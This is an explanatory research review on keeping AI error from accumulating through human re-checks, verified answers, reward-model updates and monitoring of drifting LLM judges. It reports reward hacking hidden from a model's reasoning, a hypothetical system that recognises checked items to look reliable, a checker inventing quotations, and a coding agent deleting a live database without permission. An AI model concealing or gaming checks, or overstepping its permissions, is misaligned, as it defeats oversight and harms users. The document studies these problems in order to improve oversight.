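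Once a system makes fewer mistakes than its references, correcting it to match them makes it worse. If the system is wrong on 2% of items and the references on 4%, and the two are never wrong about the same item, a check of 1,000 items finds 60 disagreements. The system is right in 40 of them. Retraining it to agree with the references would double its error rate. People can avoid this by looking into each disagreement before correcting anything. But reviewing only the disagreements misses any error that the system and the reference share.

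Such a review also makes the answers less independent. An expert who revises a solution after seeing the model's answer may be fixing an error or deferring to the model. Chandra and colleagues add that some of the experts had used AI tools to produce their original solutions. To catch mistakes that similar models share, a re-check needs at least some answers from experts who worked without such models.

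Verified answers also go out of date. *PHYRD* (2026), a physics test that is meant to be extended with newly published research, notes that each update requires rechecking the theoretical premises, reference derivations and scoring. Publication can also spoil older answers, because later models may train on them. Astra solved 46 of the 50 problems without web search, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that models have memorized much of the research literature. They had asked the experts not to publish their solutions soon, but one appeared after the experiments.

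Waiting for outcomes can settle questions that no panel can. A city eventually learns how many passengers use a new transit line, but by then the training chain may be many rounds further on. A recession may also have reduced the number of passengers, making a forecast that was reasonable at the time look wrong. And if the city built design B, the passenger count doesn't show how many people would have used design A.

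Proof checkers are the most reliable source, and AI has greatly reduced the work of using them. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom, an AI company, directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote it in 24 days as 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

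The work uncovered many small errors in the published proof and 34 more notable problems. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues write in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that one of these was a flaw in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. They avoided the flaw by taking a different route. Mathematicians had relied on this literature for decades, so even long use by experts doesn't guarantee that every step is right.

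Checking proofs this way used to take far more labor. Fifteen people once spent six years formalizing a single theorem from the classification, according to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (Han Yangmei, 2026), a Chinese news report on a separate project at Tsinghua University. The Tsinghua team's AI system covered that theorem and three others in about seven months.

Lean checks the steps in the 43.1 million lines, which nobody could read, so people only have to make sure that the definitions and the final statement match the intended meaning. Han lists faithfulness to the original text among the main difficulties of the Tsinghua project, whose system pauses and hands doubtful cases to people. The choice between transit designs A and B may have no verified answer from any source.

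### Whether the checked items represent the rest

People can check only items for which they have an answer, and those items usually differ from the rest. If the owner of the junk-mail filter telephones senders, the calls provide information mostly about senders who pick up. Ansari and colleagues reviewed 56 of the 70 problems in one of their tests because they lacked the people and expertise to review the other 14. The problems that no available expert can review could easily be the hardest.

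The selection starts earlier, because Chandra and colleagues asked for problems whose answers were easy to verify and difficult to guess. They point out that a physicist reaches such a problem only late in a project, after building a theory, choosing a question and turning it into something calculable. In their experience, current agents are much weaker at those earlier tasks. The agents often pursue details that people find uninteresting, and when a problem turns out to be too hard, they seldom find a better one. Astra's 98% is therefore good evidence about calculations but little evidence about choosing what to calculate.

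Re-checking only the work that people can verify can greatly understate the error rate. If a system has a 1% error rate on the 80% of its work that people can verify and a 20% error rate on the rest, its overall error rate is 4.8%. People who re-check only the verifiable work would measure 1%, however many items they covered. They can reduce this bias by first sampling from all the work, then doing whatever it takes to verify each item in the sample. Any item they still cannot verify should count as unknown, because leaving it out would make the remaining items look more representative than they are.

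### What a clean sample shows

If a system makes mistakes at a rate $e$, independently on each item, the chance of finding none in $n$ random items is $(1-e)^n$. For 300 items and a rate of 1%, this is about 4.9%. So if people check 300 random items and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. A limit ten times lower needs ten times as many items, so 0.1% needs about 3,000. In research physics, if checking one item takes an expert a day, each re-check of 300 items would take one person more than a working year.

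Small samples also make trends hard to detect. If the error rate doubled from 1% to 2% between two re-checks, the expected number of errors in 300 items would rise from three to six. But six or more errors would turn up about 8% of the time even if the rate had stayed at 1%. Rare disasters are even harder to detect. If one task in 10,000 ends in disaster, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including such a task.

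These figures assume that the check detects every error in the sample. If it detects only 70% of them, a clean sample of 300 supports an upper limit of about 1.4% on the error rate instead of 1%. If it never detects a certain kind of error, a clean sample of any size supports no limit on how common that kind is. The errors that a check misses may be the ones that training has made most common, as with the evaluators who approved convincing wrong answers.

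A re-check can also go wrong in how it compares answers. In one physics problem that Ansari and colleagues reviewed, the model gave the tension in a rope as $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, while the reference answer was $\sqrt{6}P/18$. The two are equal, but the automatic grader gave no credit because they were written differently. A grader can also be too generous. *PHYRD* warns that a matching number does not show that the argument behind it is valid. A system that reaches a right answer by a bad argument may pass the check and then use the same argument on a problem where it gives a wrong answer.

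### How much error a check has to remove

If a re-check finds three errors among 300 items, people can correct those three. But if the system produced 30,000 items at the same error rate, about 297 errors remain. To stop errors from accumulating, people have to use the findings to change the system, usually by retraining it, and the change has to carry over to items they never saw. The correction rate, $c$, is the share of all existing error that the re-check removes in this way.

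A simple model, based on the earlier formula for accumulating error, shows how high it has to be. In each round, the share of wrong answers, $e$, changes by

$$e \to a\,e + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is again the new error and $a$ is the growth factor for old errors (called $c$ in the earlier formula). After $L$ rounds, the old error has grown to $a^L e$. The new errors, including their own growth, add

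$$b = \varepsilon\,\frac{a^L - 1}{a - 1}.$$

A re-check after those $L$ rounds leaves a share $1-c$ of the total, so the error is then

$$e' = (1-c)\left(a^L e + b\right).$$

The contribution of the old error shrinks from one re-check to the next only if

$$(1-c)\,a^L < 1.$$

The table shows the error just before and just after each re-check when $a = 1.2$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the starting error is 1%, and a re-check happens every five rounds. These values are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

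| Round | No re-checks | $c = 0.8$ | $c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 9.9%, then 2.0% | 9.9%, then 5.0% |
| 10 | 32.2% | 12.4%, then 2.5% | 19.8%, then 9.9% |
| 15 | 87.4% | 13.6%, then 2.7% | 32.1%, then 16.0% |
| 20 | Formula exceeds 100% | 14.2%, then 2.8% | 47.3%, then 23.7% |
| 25 | Formula exceeds 100% | 14.5%, then 2.9% | 66.3%, then 33.2% |

Over five rounds, old errors grow by a factor of about 2.5, so a re-check has to remove more than about 60% of them to stop the error from growing. With a correction rate of 0.8, the error settles into a cycle between about 3% and 15%. With a rate of 0.5, it keeps growing even though each re-check removes half of it. If errors doubled each round, the smallest multiplier in the older bound for gradual self-training, a re-check would have to remove about 97% of them.

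More frequent re-checks can make up for a lower correction rate. At a rate of 0.5, re-checking every three rounds stops the growth, but the error still swings between about 13% and 27%. Re-checking every round keeps the error between 1.25% and 2.5%, but takes three times as many re-checks.

Few experiments report a correction rate directly, but Kutasov and colleagues' work on Claude gives a rough idea of how much it can vary. Their results correspond to a correction rate of about 0.32 for training on examples of good behavior alone, and about 0.86 when the examples also explained the ethical reasoning. In the illustration, only the second method would succeed. Both figures come from one round of training and one test, so they may not hold for later rounds.

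A re-check can also introduce errors. Li and colleagues cite research showing that language models sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones when asked to reconsider. If a re-check with a correction rate of 0.8 also makes 2% of the right answers wrong, it raises the error rate whenever that rate started below about 2.4%. The lower the initial error rate, the fewer right answers a re-check can change to wrong ones before it does more harm than good.

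The model's most doubtful assumption is a constant correction rate. Suppose the check detects four fifths of all new errors, which people then correct completely, but never detects the kind that makes up the remaining fifth. The first re-check removes 80% of the error, as in the table. But the undetected errors grow by 20% per round, and each round adds new ones. By round 20, they make about 45% of the system's answers wrong, and the re-check removes only about 12% of the total error. People who had measured the correction rate only once, at the start, would expect an error below 15%.

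### How far apart checks can be

Li and colleagues approach the timing of checks from a target for reliability. They divide a long task into units, such as one cycle in which a coding agent edits a program, tests it and tries again. Let $p$ be the lowest probability that a unit is correct, given that the earlier ones were. A stretch of $L$ units that starts out correct then stays entirely correct with probability at least $p^L$. If people want this to be at least $\tau$, the longest stretch they can allow between checks is

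$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. For $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the answer is 13 units, because $0.95^{13}$ is about 0.51 and $0.95^{14}$ about 0.49. Raising the target to 0.9 reduces the stretch to two units. Raising $p$ to 0.99 instead, with $\tau$ still at 0.5, extends it to 68, so better systems need fewer checks.

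A developer has to know $p$ to use the formula, and measuring $p$ requires verified answers. If $p$ is actually 0.90 instead of 0.95, the guarantee for 13 units falls from 51% to 25%.

The formula also leaves out how good the checks are. Li and colleagues add a second quantity, $q$, the lowest probability that a check corrects a stretch of work that contains an error. Assuming that checks never spoil correct work, a stretch is right after its check with probability at least $p^L + (1-p^L)q$. A task of 100 units needs eight checks at a spacing of 13, so the risk that at least one of them leaves an error behind is at most

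$$1 - \left[p^L + (1-p^L)\,q\right]^8.$$

The formula gives 3.8% if each check corrects a faulty stretch 99% of the time, and about 72% if it does so 70% of the time. The recommended spacing is 13 in both cases, so a developer who followed the spacing rule without measuring how often the checks correct faults could have either a fairly safe process or one with almost no guarantee.

Human checkers would find 99% hard to reach. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. They recommend measuring how well checks correct errors in the actual working arrangement, and recording both the errors people fix and the correct answers they spoil.

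At first sight the calculation seems to favor checking only once. With a single check after all 100 units and $q$ at 99%, the limit on the risk is

$$(1 - 0.95^{100}) \times 0.01,$$

or 0.99%, compared with 3.8% for eight checks. But the two limits describe different events. The 3.8% covers a failure at any of the eight checks, including one that a later check repairs, while the 0.99% covers only errors that remain after the final check. Li and colleagues warn that these limits alone cannot show which schedule is better.

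The low figure for a single check also depends on assuming that $q$ stays the same however much has gone wrong. If each unit fails 5% of the time, a stretch of 13 units contains less than one error on average, while the full 100 units contain five. The formula still uses the same 99% chance that a check puts everything right. It would be more natural to assume that a check repairs each error 99% of the time, so that it repairs all of five errors only about 95% of the time. If the errors are also independent, the chance that at least one survives the whole task is about 4.9%, whether people check once at the end or eight times along the way.

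In practice errors are rarely independent, because later work builds on earlier work. A mistake in the tenth unit may mean redoing the next ninety, and the person at the end has to trace the problem back through all of them, so it is better to check earlier. Some mistakes also can't be repaired. Li and colleagues mention a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database without permission when nobody was supposed to change the code. They recommend a check before any serious irreversible action, regardless of the schedule.

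### Items that nobody checks

People can use a re-check to judge the rest of the work only if the system treats checked and unchecked items alike. Ordinary software does, but a model trained with penalties for behavior that people notice may learn to hide that behavior instead of giving it up.

Google found an example while preparing its Gemini 4 Argon model, whose safety measures are introduced in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut that the developers didn't intend. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent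 in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a good measure of how often the model hacked, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. A monitor that read only the reasoning could have found 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, so it would have reported a decline of about 10% while hacking rose by about a quarter. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the concealment. The penalized run was small, and the penalty acted on reasoning rather than on a sample of verified answers, so it doesn't show that re-checks have the same effect. But it is another case of a signal becoming less reliable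 once training acts on it. Google's researchers noticed the problem because they measured the solutions as well as the reasoning.

A similar problem would arise if a system could recognize the items that people check. Suppose it gets 20% of ordinary items wrong but recognizes 95% of the checked items and takes enough care to get all of those right. The re-check would then show an error rate of 1%. Checking more items in the same way would make people more confident in that figure without correcting it.

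People also may not know which abilities to look for. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, but nobody knew this when the model was released because no test for that ability existed yet.

This makes it risky to use the same verified answers for correction and measurement. Correcting a system means training it on what the re-check found, and that training may teach it to recognize checked items. Developers can reserve some answers for measurement only, but they then need more answers for each re-check. They can also pick items at random from the system's ordinary work after that work is done, so that nothing marks them in advance. Someone then has to find the right answer to each item, including problems that would take an expert several days and some that no expert can solve.

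## What experiments with repeated human checks have found

Developers can train a system on newly verified answers, or keep those answers out of training and use them to decide when to stop. They can also return a drifting model to an earlier state, which requires no new answers. Researchers have tried all three methods, but in most of the experiments a program or an existing dataset supplied the "human" answers. The results are therefore better evidence about when and where to check than about whether people can do the checking.

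### Updated and frozen reward models

A fixed reward model can start to mislead an agent because the agent keeps finding new kinds of behavior. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) studied this with agents that learned nine Atari games without seeing the score. To train the reward model, an annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and picked the one closer to the goal. The annotator made 500 comparisons at the start and another 6,300 during training, always on the agent's latest play. In most runs the annotator was a program that picked the clip with the higher game score.

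The researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Although the frozen model had already learned from all 6,800 comparisons, the new agent did not do significantly better in any game than one trained with a model that was still learning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose dramatically while the real score collapsed, because the agent had found behavior that the model overrated. Leike and colleagues reprint a graph of this, and consider such exploitation possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling.

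When the annotator kept comparing clips during training, the real score sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose. Once the agent used a loophole often enough for it to appear in the clips, the annotator could mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

Both kinds of model had learned from the same number of comparisons, so the amount of feedback doesn't explain the difference. The updated model learned from feedback on the agent it was training, while the frozen one learned only from feedback on an earlier agent. The clips people compared, in 6,800 pairs, add up to 340,000 steps, about 0.7% of the 50 million steps each agent took.

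In most games, human annotators' feedback worked about as well as the program's, but it was clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Some annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and agents trained on the resulting rewards got stuck repeating fruitless behavior. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators also penalized dying, which the game score does not. Regular updates from human feedback therefore pass on people's mistakes and priorities along with their knowledge of the game.

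Constant feedback may also cost too much. Leike and colleagues suggest that the agent help decide when it needs feedback, for example by reporting its uncertainty.

### Buying labels where the classifier is unsure

A similar idea works well in the setting of gradual self-training. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Online Continual Adaptation with Active Self-Training*, let a classifier ask for a few true labels as the data drifted. It sees one example at a time and computes a score, $H$, which is close to zero when the example lies near the boundary between the classes. It then asks for the true label with probability

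$$\frac{\sigma}{\sigma + |H|},$$

where $\sigma$ sets how freely it asks. An example exactly on the boundary always gets a label, and one with a score of $9\sigma$ has a 10% chance. One model learns only from these labels and provides pseudo-labels for the other examples. A second model learns from both and makes the final predictions.

In the number-line example, this rule would probably have selected the points that had just crossed the boundary, which were the ones the classifier needed true labels for.

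The table compares this rule with spending the same number of labels at random, and with a standard method that uses every label.

| Data | Share of examples labeled | Labels where unsure | Labels at random | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School portraits | 3.8% | 93.7% | 92.7% | 94.0% |
| Forest cover types | 2.3% | 76.8% | 76.1% | 76.8% |
| Rotated digits | 6.4% | 86.8% | 84.9% | 88.1% |

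The table shows that using a small share of the new labels can give almost the same accuracy as using all of them. Zhou and colleagues did not test a version without new labels, so we can't tell from the table how much the labels added. These accuracies cover the whole stream, so they can't be compared with the earlier figures for the latest portraits alone.

Their theory makes a stronger case for new labels. It uses regret, the total loss beyond what the best classifier for each moment would have had. For any method that gets no labels along the way, some stream that meets their assumptions makes the regret grow in proportion to the number of examples, $T$. The average extra loss then never disappears. With purchased labels and separable classes, regret grows no faster than

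$$V^{1/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

apart from constant factors and terms that don't grow with $T$. Here $V$ is the total amount of drift. If $V$ stays the same while the stream becomes a thousand times longer, the limit on the average extra loss falls to a tenth. But if the data keeps drifting at a steady rate, $V$ grows with $T$, and the bound again grows in proportion to $T$. Labels then limit the error without eliminating it, and even a method that sees every label can't guarantee a better rate.

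The labels came from the datasets, so nobody had to label the examples the rule selected. The rule also seldom selects examples on which the classifier is confidently wrong. Such mistakes can be common, as they were for Google DeepMind's fact-checking AI.

### Four rounds of preference training

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, came closer to a chain of language models. In each of four rounds, the current language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. A reward model with seven billion parameters stood in for the human labelers and picked the better answer. A much smaller reward model learned to predict those picks, and the language model was then trained to get higher scores from the smaller model. The large reward model also provided the "real" scores used to judge the results.

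In the first round, the real score rose at first but fell below zero once training had moved the language model's outputs far from where they started, to a KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) of about 200. By the fourth round, the real score stayed positive even at that distance. Later rounds overfit less because each new reward model was trained on answers more like those it would have to score. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some overfitting remained after the fourth.

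Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far gave the best results. By the fourth round, a model trained this way had four times as many labels as one trained only on the latest round. When Wolf and colleagues kept the total number of labels constant, a mixture of old and new labels did only slightly better than new labels alone, so the larger number of labels probably explains most of the advantage.

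The large reward model applied the same standard in every round, however persuasive the answers had become. The experiment therefore shows what repeated labeling can achieve if the labelers stay equally reliable. Wen and colleagues' human evaluators became less reliable, approving far more of a language model's wrong answers after it was trained.

### Using verified answers as a stop signal

Developers may not have enough verified answers to train on, but a small set can show when training has started to do harm. *RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to judge other models' answers against lists of rules. For each rule, the judge explained its reasoning and decided whether the answer complied. A copy of the model, the checker, then scored the reasoning from 0 to 4. This score was the judge's only reward, and it was assigned without using known correct verdicts.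 After every training step, the checker was updated to match the judge.

The researchers kept 100 prompts, with about 250 difficult rules, for which people had verified the right verdicts. Every ten steps they measured the judge's accuracy on these rules, $A$, and the checker's average error as a fraction of its scale, $e$. They combined the two as

$$V = \frac{A + 2(1 - e)}{3}.$$

The checker's error counts twice because training depends on the difference between two attempts' scores, both of which can be wrong. For the main model, which had nine billion parameters, $V$ was highest at step 130.

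| Point in training | Accuracy on verified rules | Checker's average error (0–4 scale) | $V$ | Accuracy on a medical test | Correlation with human ratings of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.8% | 1.64 | 0.60 | 82.5% | 0.422 |
| Step 130 | 73.7% | 1.03 | 0.74 | 85.9% | 0.441 |
| Step 200 | 75.9% | 1.32 | 0.70 | 82.9% | 0.345 |

Accuracy on the verified rules was 12.9 points higher at step 130 than at the start, and it was still higher at step 200. A developer who watched only this figure would have kept training while the judge got worse at other tasks. The warning sign was the checker's growing error. Late in training, it gave mediocre reasoning a 3 or a 4 and occasionally invented quotations to justify a high score.

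The 12.9-point improvement is inflated because Liu and colleagues measured it on the same 100 prompts they used to choose the stopping point. On three tests not used for that choice, the judge improved by 3.4, 3.1 and 1.6 points. Only one of the three models showed the misleading late rise in accuracy. The other two gained 3.9 and 5.2 points on the verified rules and then lost some of that by the end. For one of them, choosing by accuracy alone would have led to the same stopping point.

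The signal is also rather noisy with 100 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for $V$ at step 130 (0.685 to 0.797) includes the value of about 0.70 at step 200. Comparing the two steps prompt by prompt would be more precise, and the best step barely moved when Liu and colleagues left out a third of the prompts. Still, a smaller decline could easily go unnoticed. The reference answers weren't fully independent of AI either, because a language model proposed them before people checked them.

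An earlier version shows why developers need some outside answers even to tell whether training works. The checker and the judge both gave yes-or-no verdicts in the same format, so training that made the judge say "yes" more often also made the checker approve more often. The reward rose by half, while accuracy on the verified rules stayed almost the same. Having the checker give a single number instead removed this shortcut.

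Updating the checker helped for a while, even though the updates added no verified answers. With a frozen checker, the judge never exceeded 62.7% on the verified rules. In the Atari experiments, by contrast, every update to the reward model also added new outside feedback, which may be why exploitation didn't last there. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the decline showed up on the verified prompts, but they weren't used to correct it, and the remedy was to discard everything after step 130.

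### Returning to the original model

A reset goes further back, to the model from before any adaptation. Researchers have studied resets in continual test-time adaptation, where an image classifier keeps adjusting itself to unlabeled pictures while in use. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested such methods on long streams of pictures with slowly changing distortions, such as blur and noise. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than the unadapted classifier. Resetting the classifier at regular intervals did as well as those methods or better.

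A reset removes drift by discarding everything the model has learned since the start, right or wrong, so it adds no information about new tasks. Suppose a junk-mail filter from January would misclassify 10% of June's mail, while a filter that has been retraining itself since January misclassifies 15%. Restoring the January filter reduces the error only to 10%. If December's mail looks even less like January's, the same reset may leave an error of 20%. In iterated amplification, resetting X would bring back a model that answers at random.

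Resets are more useful if the new information is stored outside the model. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the most reliable method restarted the language model from its original version in every round but kept all the preference labels. This discarded bad habits while preserving what earlier rounds had revealed about good answers. When training instead continued from the latest model, using a mixture of old and new labels, the model overfitted again in the second round, and its average real score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting partway between the old and new models worked better but didn't fix the worst runs.

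The drawback of restarting is that each round has to repeat the earlier training and can't build on a model that was already good. Keeping the original human data in every round is a related defense against model collapse, the decline in quality when models train on each other's output.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

Companies often use a language model as a judge to score their AI products continuously. If the scores fall, the product may have got worse, or an update from the judge's provider may have changed the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these two causes with a fixed set of human-rated items that the current judge regularly rescores. The items and their human ratings stay the same, so if the judge's scores drift from the human ratings, the judge must have changed.

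Let $y$ be the judge's score for one of these items and $h$ the human rating, both between 0 and 1. Li converts the difference to

$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2},$$

and records its average at the start, $g_0$. To test whether the judge has become harsher, the monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each item by

$$1 + \lambda\,(g_0 - g).$$

The size of the bet, $\lambda$, depends only on earlier items. If the judge hasn't changed, this factor averages 1, and the evidence has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Li runs ten such tests, for harsher and more lenient scoring on each of five qualities, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring continues. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary statistical test at the 5% level after every item, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

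In one experiment, Li switched the judge from one version of Google's Gemini to another partway through streams of 1,200 assistant responses. The new judge was slightly more lenient and raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. When the monitor rescored one of 200 fixed items after every five responses, it detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 responses. When it rescored one of 50 fixed items after every 20 responses, it detected the change in only four runs. On a second dataset, of summaries, the monitor detected the change in 50 of 60 runs with the larger set.

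A harsher judge is more dangerous because it can make a healthy product look worse. Li made the judge harsher by telling the same model to grade more strictly. The method attributed the apparent fall in quality to the product in 10 of 120 runs on assistant responses and in none on summaries. To keep these errors low, it waited up to 300 items after an apparent fall to see whether results on the fixed set would show that the judge had changed. When the fixed set was too small or came up too rarely, a simulated harsh judge often triggered the product alarm first, and the method attributed the fall to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

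This kind of check only detects a problem, and a team still has to repair the judge or the product. An unchanged result is weaker evidence than a changed one, because the judge may have changed only on kinds of work that the fixed items don't include.

### Labels that companies keep renewing

Fixed items also can't show how well a judge handles new products or new kinds of customers. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta repeatedly audits its LLM judges against fresh human labels. The judges assess conversations between customers and AI agents that represent businesses. When a conversation goes wrong, they must decide whether the agent failed or the business never provided the necessary information.

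Luo and Gao measure a judge by the share of real problems it flags minus the share of problem-free cases it also flags. A result of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the verdicts are uninformative. The difference, $J$, also determines how much of a real change appears in the measurements. If the judge's error rates stay the same,

$$\text{measured change} = J \times \text{real change}.$$

With a $J$ of 0.55, for example, a real rise of 10 points in agent failures would appear as a rise of 5.5.

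When Meta first audited its judges on live conversations, $J$ was −0.022 for failures by the agent. The judges had been in use for over a year, and each of their parts had looked acceptable when measured separately. In later audits, $J$ rose to 0.22, 0.33 and then 0.550. For missing business information, it rose from 0.299 to 0.686.

Here the checks did lead to corrections. A person and the judge first assess a conversation independently. If they disagree, a more experienced reviewer sees both verdicts and the judge's reasoning, and decides. Meta then corrects the label, rewrites the guidelines or improves the judge, depending on what caused the disagreement. Experts also audit a sample of the decisions.

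The human reviewers improved during the same months. Since the judge, the guidelines, the reviewers' training and the sample of conversations all changed, nobody can tell which change helped most. One continuous record covers four and a half months of improvement followed by about ten weeks with almost none. During those ten weeks, the judge lost about two fifths of its earlier gain on missing business information. The reviewers' labels then stopped disagreeing with the audit labels. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from that point on as impossible to measure, because audit labels that always match the reviewers' labels can't reveal the reviewers' mistakes.

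Netflix collects new human labels on a fixed schedule. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM judges that check the short messages telling viewers why they might like a title. The judges block bad messages and tell the model that writes them what to fix. The first reference set had about 900 human-labeled messages, and people rated about 300 more each week during live tests. When the judges' agreement with the human raters falls too far, an automatic process rewrites the judges' instructions, and people review the changes before they take effect.

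That process also checks whether the judge rejected a bad message for the wrong reason, since a wrong reason would mislead the writing model. A second language model compares the judge's reason with the human rater's. It agreed with people in 98.6% of 300 such comparisons. In tests with three sets of instructions, correcting wrong reasons as well as wrong verdicts improved detection of bad messages more than correcting verdicts alone, except where the original instructions already worked very well.

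In a five-week trial, showing the messages led viewers to watch more titles that were new to them than showing no message did. The trial didn't include judges without weekly updates, so it can't show how much the new labels contributed.

### Fixed or renewed reference sets

A fixed set makes results comparable over time. If a junk-mail filter gets 95% of the same 200 messages right in January and 90% in June, the filter has changed. But by June, people may want the newsletters they marked as junk in January. The filter would then lose points for delivering those newsletters, and retraining it on the January labels would make it worse.

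A fresh set from June reflects current mail and wishes, but a lower score on it is harder to interpret. The filter may have got worse, the mail may be harder to sort, or the new raters may apply a different standard. Having the June raters relabel some of the January messages would help, because any difference between the old and new labels would come from the raters or from what they now want.

This is a good reason to keep both a renewed set and a fixed one. Meta renews the labels it uses for live audits and keeps a separate fixed set, aligned with its experts, for testing new versions of a judge. Li also recommends refreshing the fixed items from time to time, in case the standard of quality changes. Netflix adds new examples to its old ones, so it could still score the original 900 separately.

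A fixed set loses its independence if developers keep choosing the version that does best on it, because they gradually fit the system to that set. Fresh labels can also lose their independence if raters learn from the same guidelines and feedback as the judge.

### How hard the tasks were to judge

The experiments differ in whether their reference depended on people, and in what those people had to judge.

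| Study | Source of the reference | How often it was used | What it did | Difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues | Mostly a program reading the game score | In batches throughout training | Corrected the reward model | Easy in most games |
| Zhou and colleagues | Existing labels | For 2% to 18% of examples | Corrected the classifier | Easy for portraits and digits |
| Wolf and colleagues | A larger reward model | 1,000 comparisons per round | Reduced overfitting | Not tested |
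| Liu and colleagues | AI labels that people verified | Every ten steps | Chose when to stop | Mixed, often checks of format |
| Li | Existing human ratings | After every fifth item | Detected a changed judge | Moderate |
| Luo and Gao | Audited human labels | Repeatedly on live conversations | Detected and helped correct errors | Hard |
| Kong and colleagues | New human ratings | About 300 a week during tests | Detected drift and prompted new instructions | Fairly easy |

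The strongest evidence that checks correct errors comes from tasks with a reliable answer, such as a game score or the label on a portrait. Meta's task is the clearest exception. In the final audit, its human review process scored 0.611 for identifying failures by the agent and 0.553 for identifying missing business information, so people also missed many problems or reported false ones. The judge did better than people on missing information, possibly because a program can search a company's records more systematically. Audits still helped, although the auditors had to revise some of their labels.

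Tasks in amplification and recursive reward modeling get harder from one round to the next by design, which was not true even of Meta's task. OpenAI's book experiment did move from passages to whole novels, but readers of the whole books rated the summaries only after training. Their ratings show how much error had built up, but not whether regular checks would have removed it. To test that, researchers could have readers rate whole-book summaries between rounds and use their corrections in the next round.
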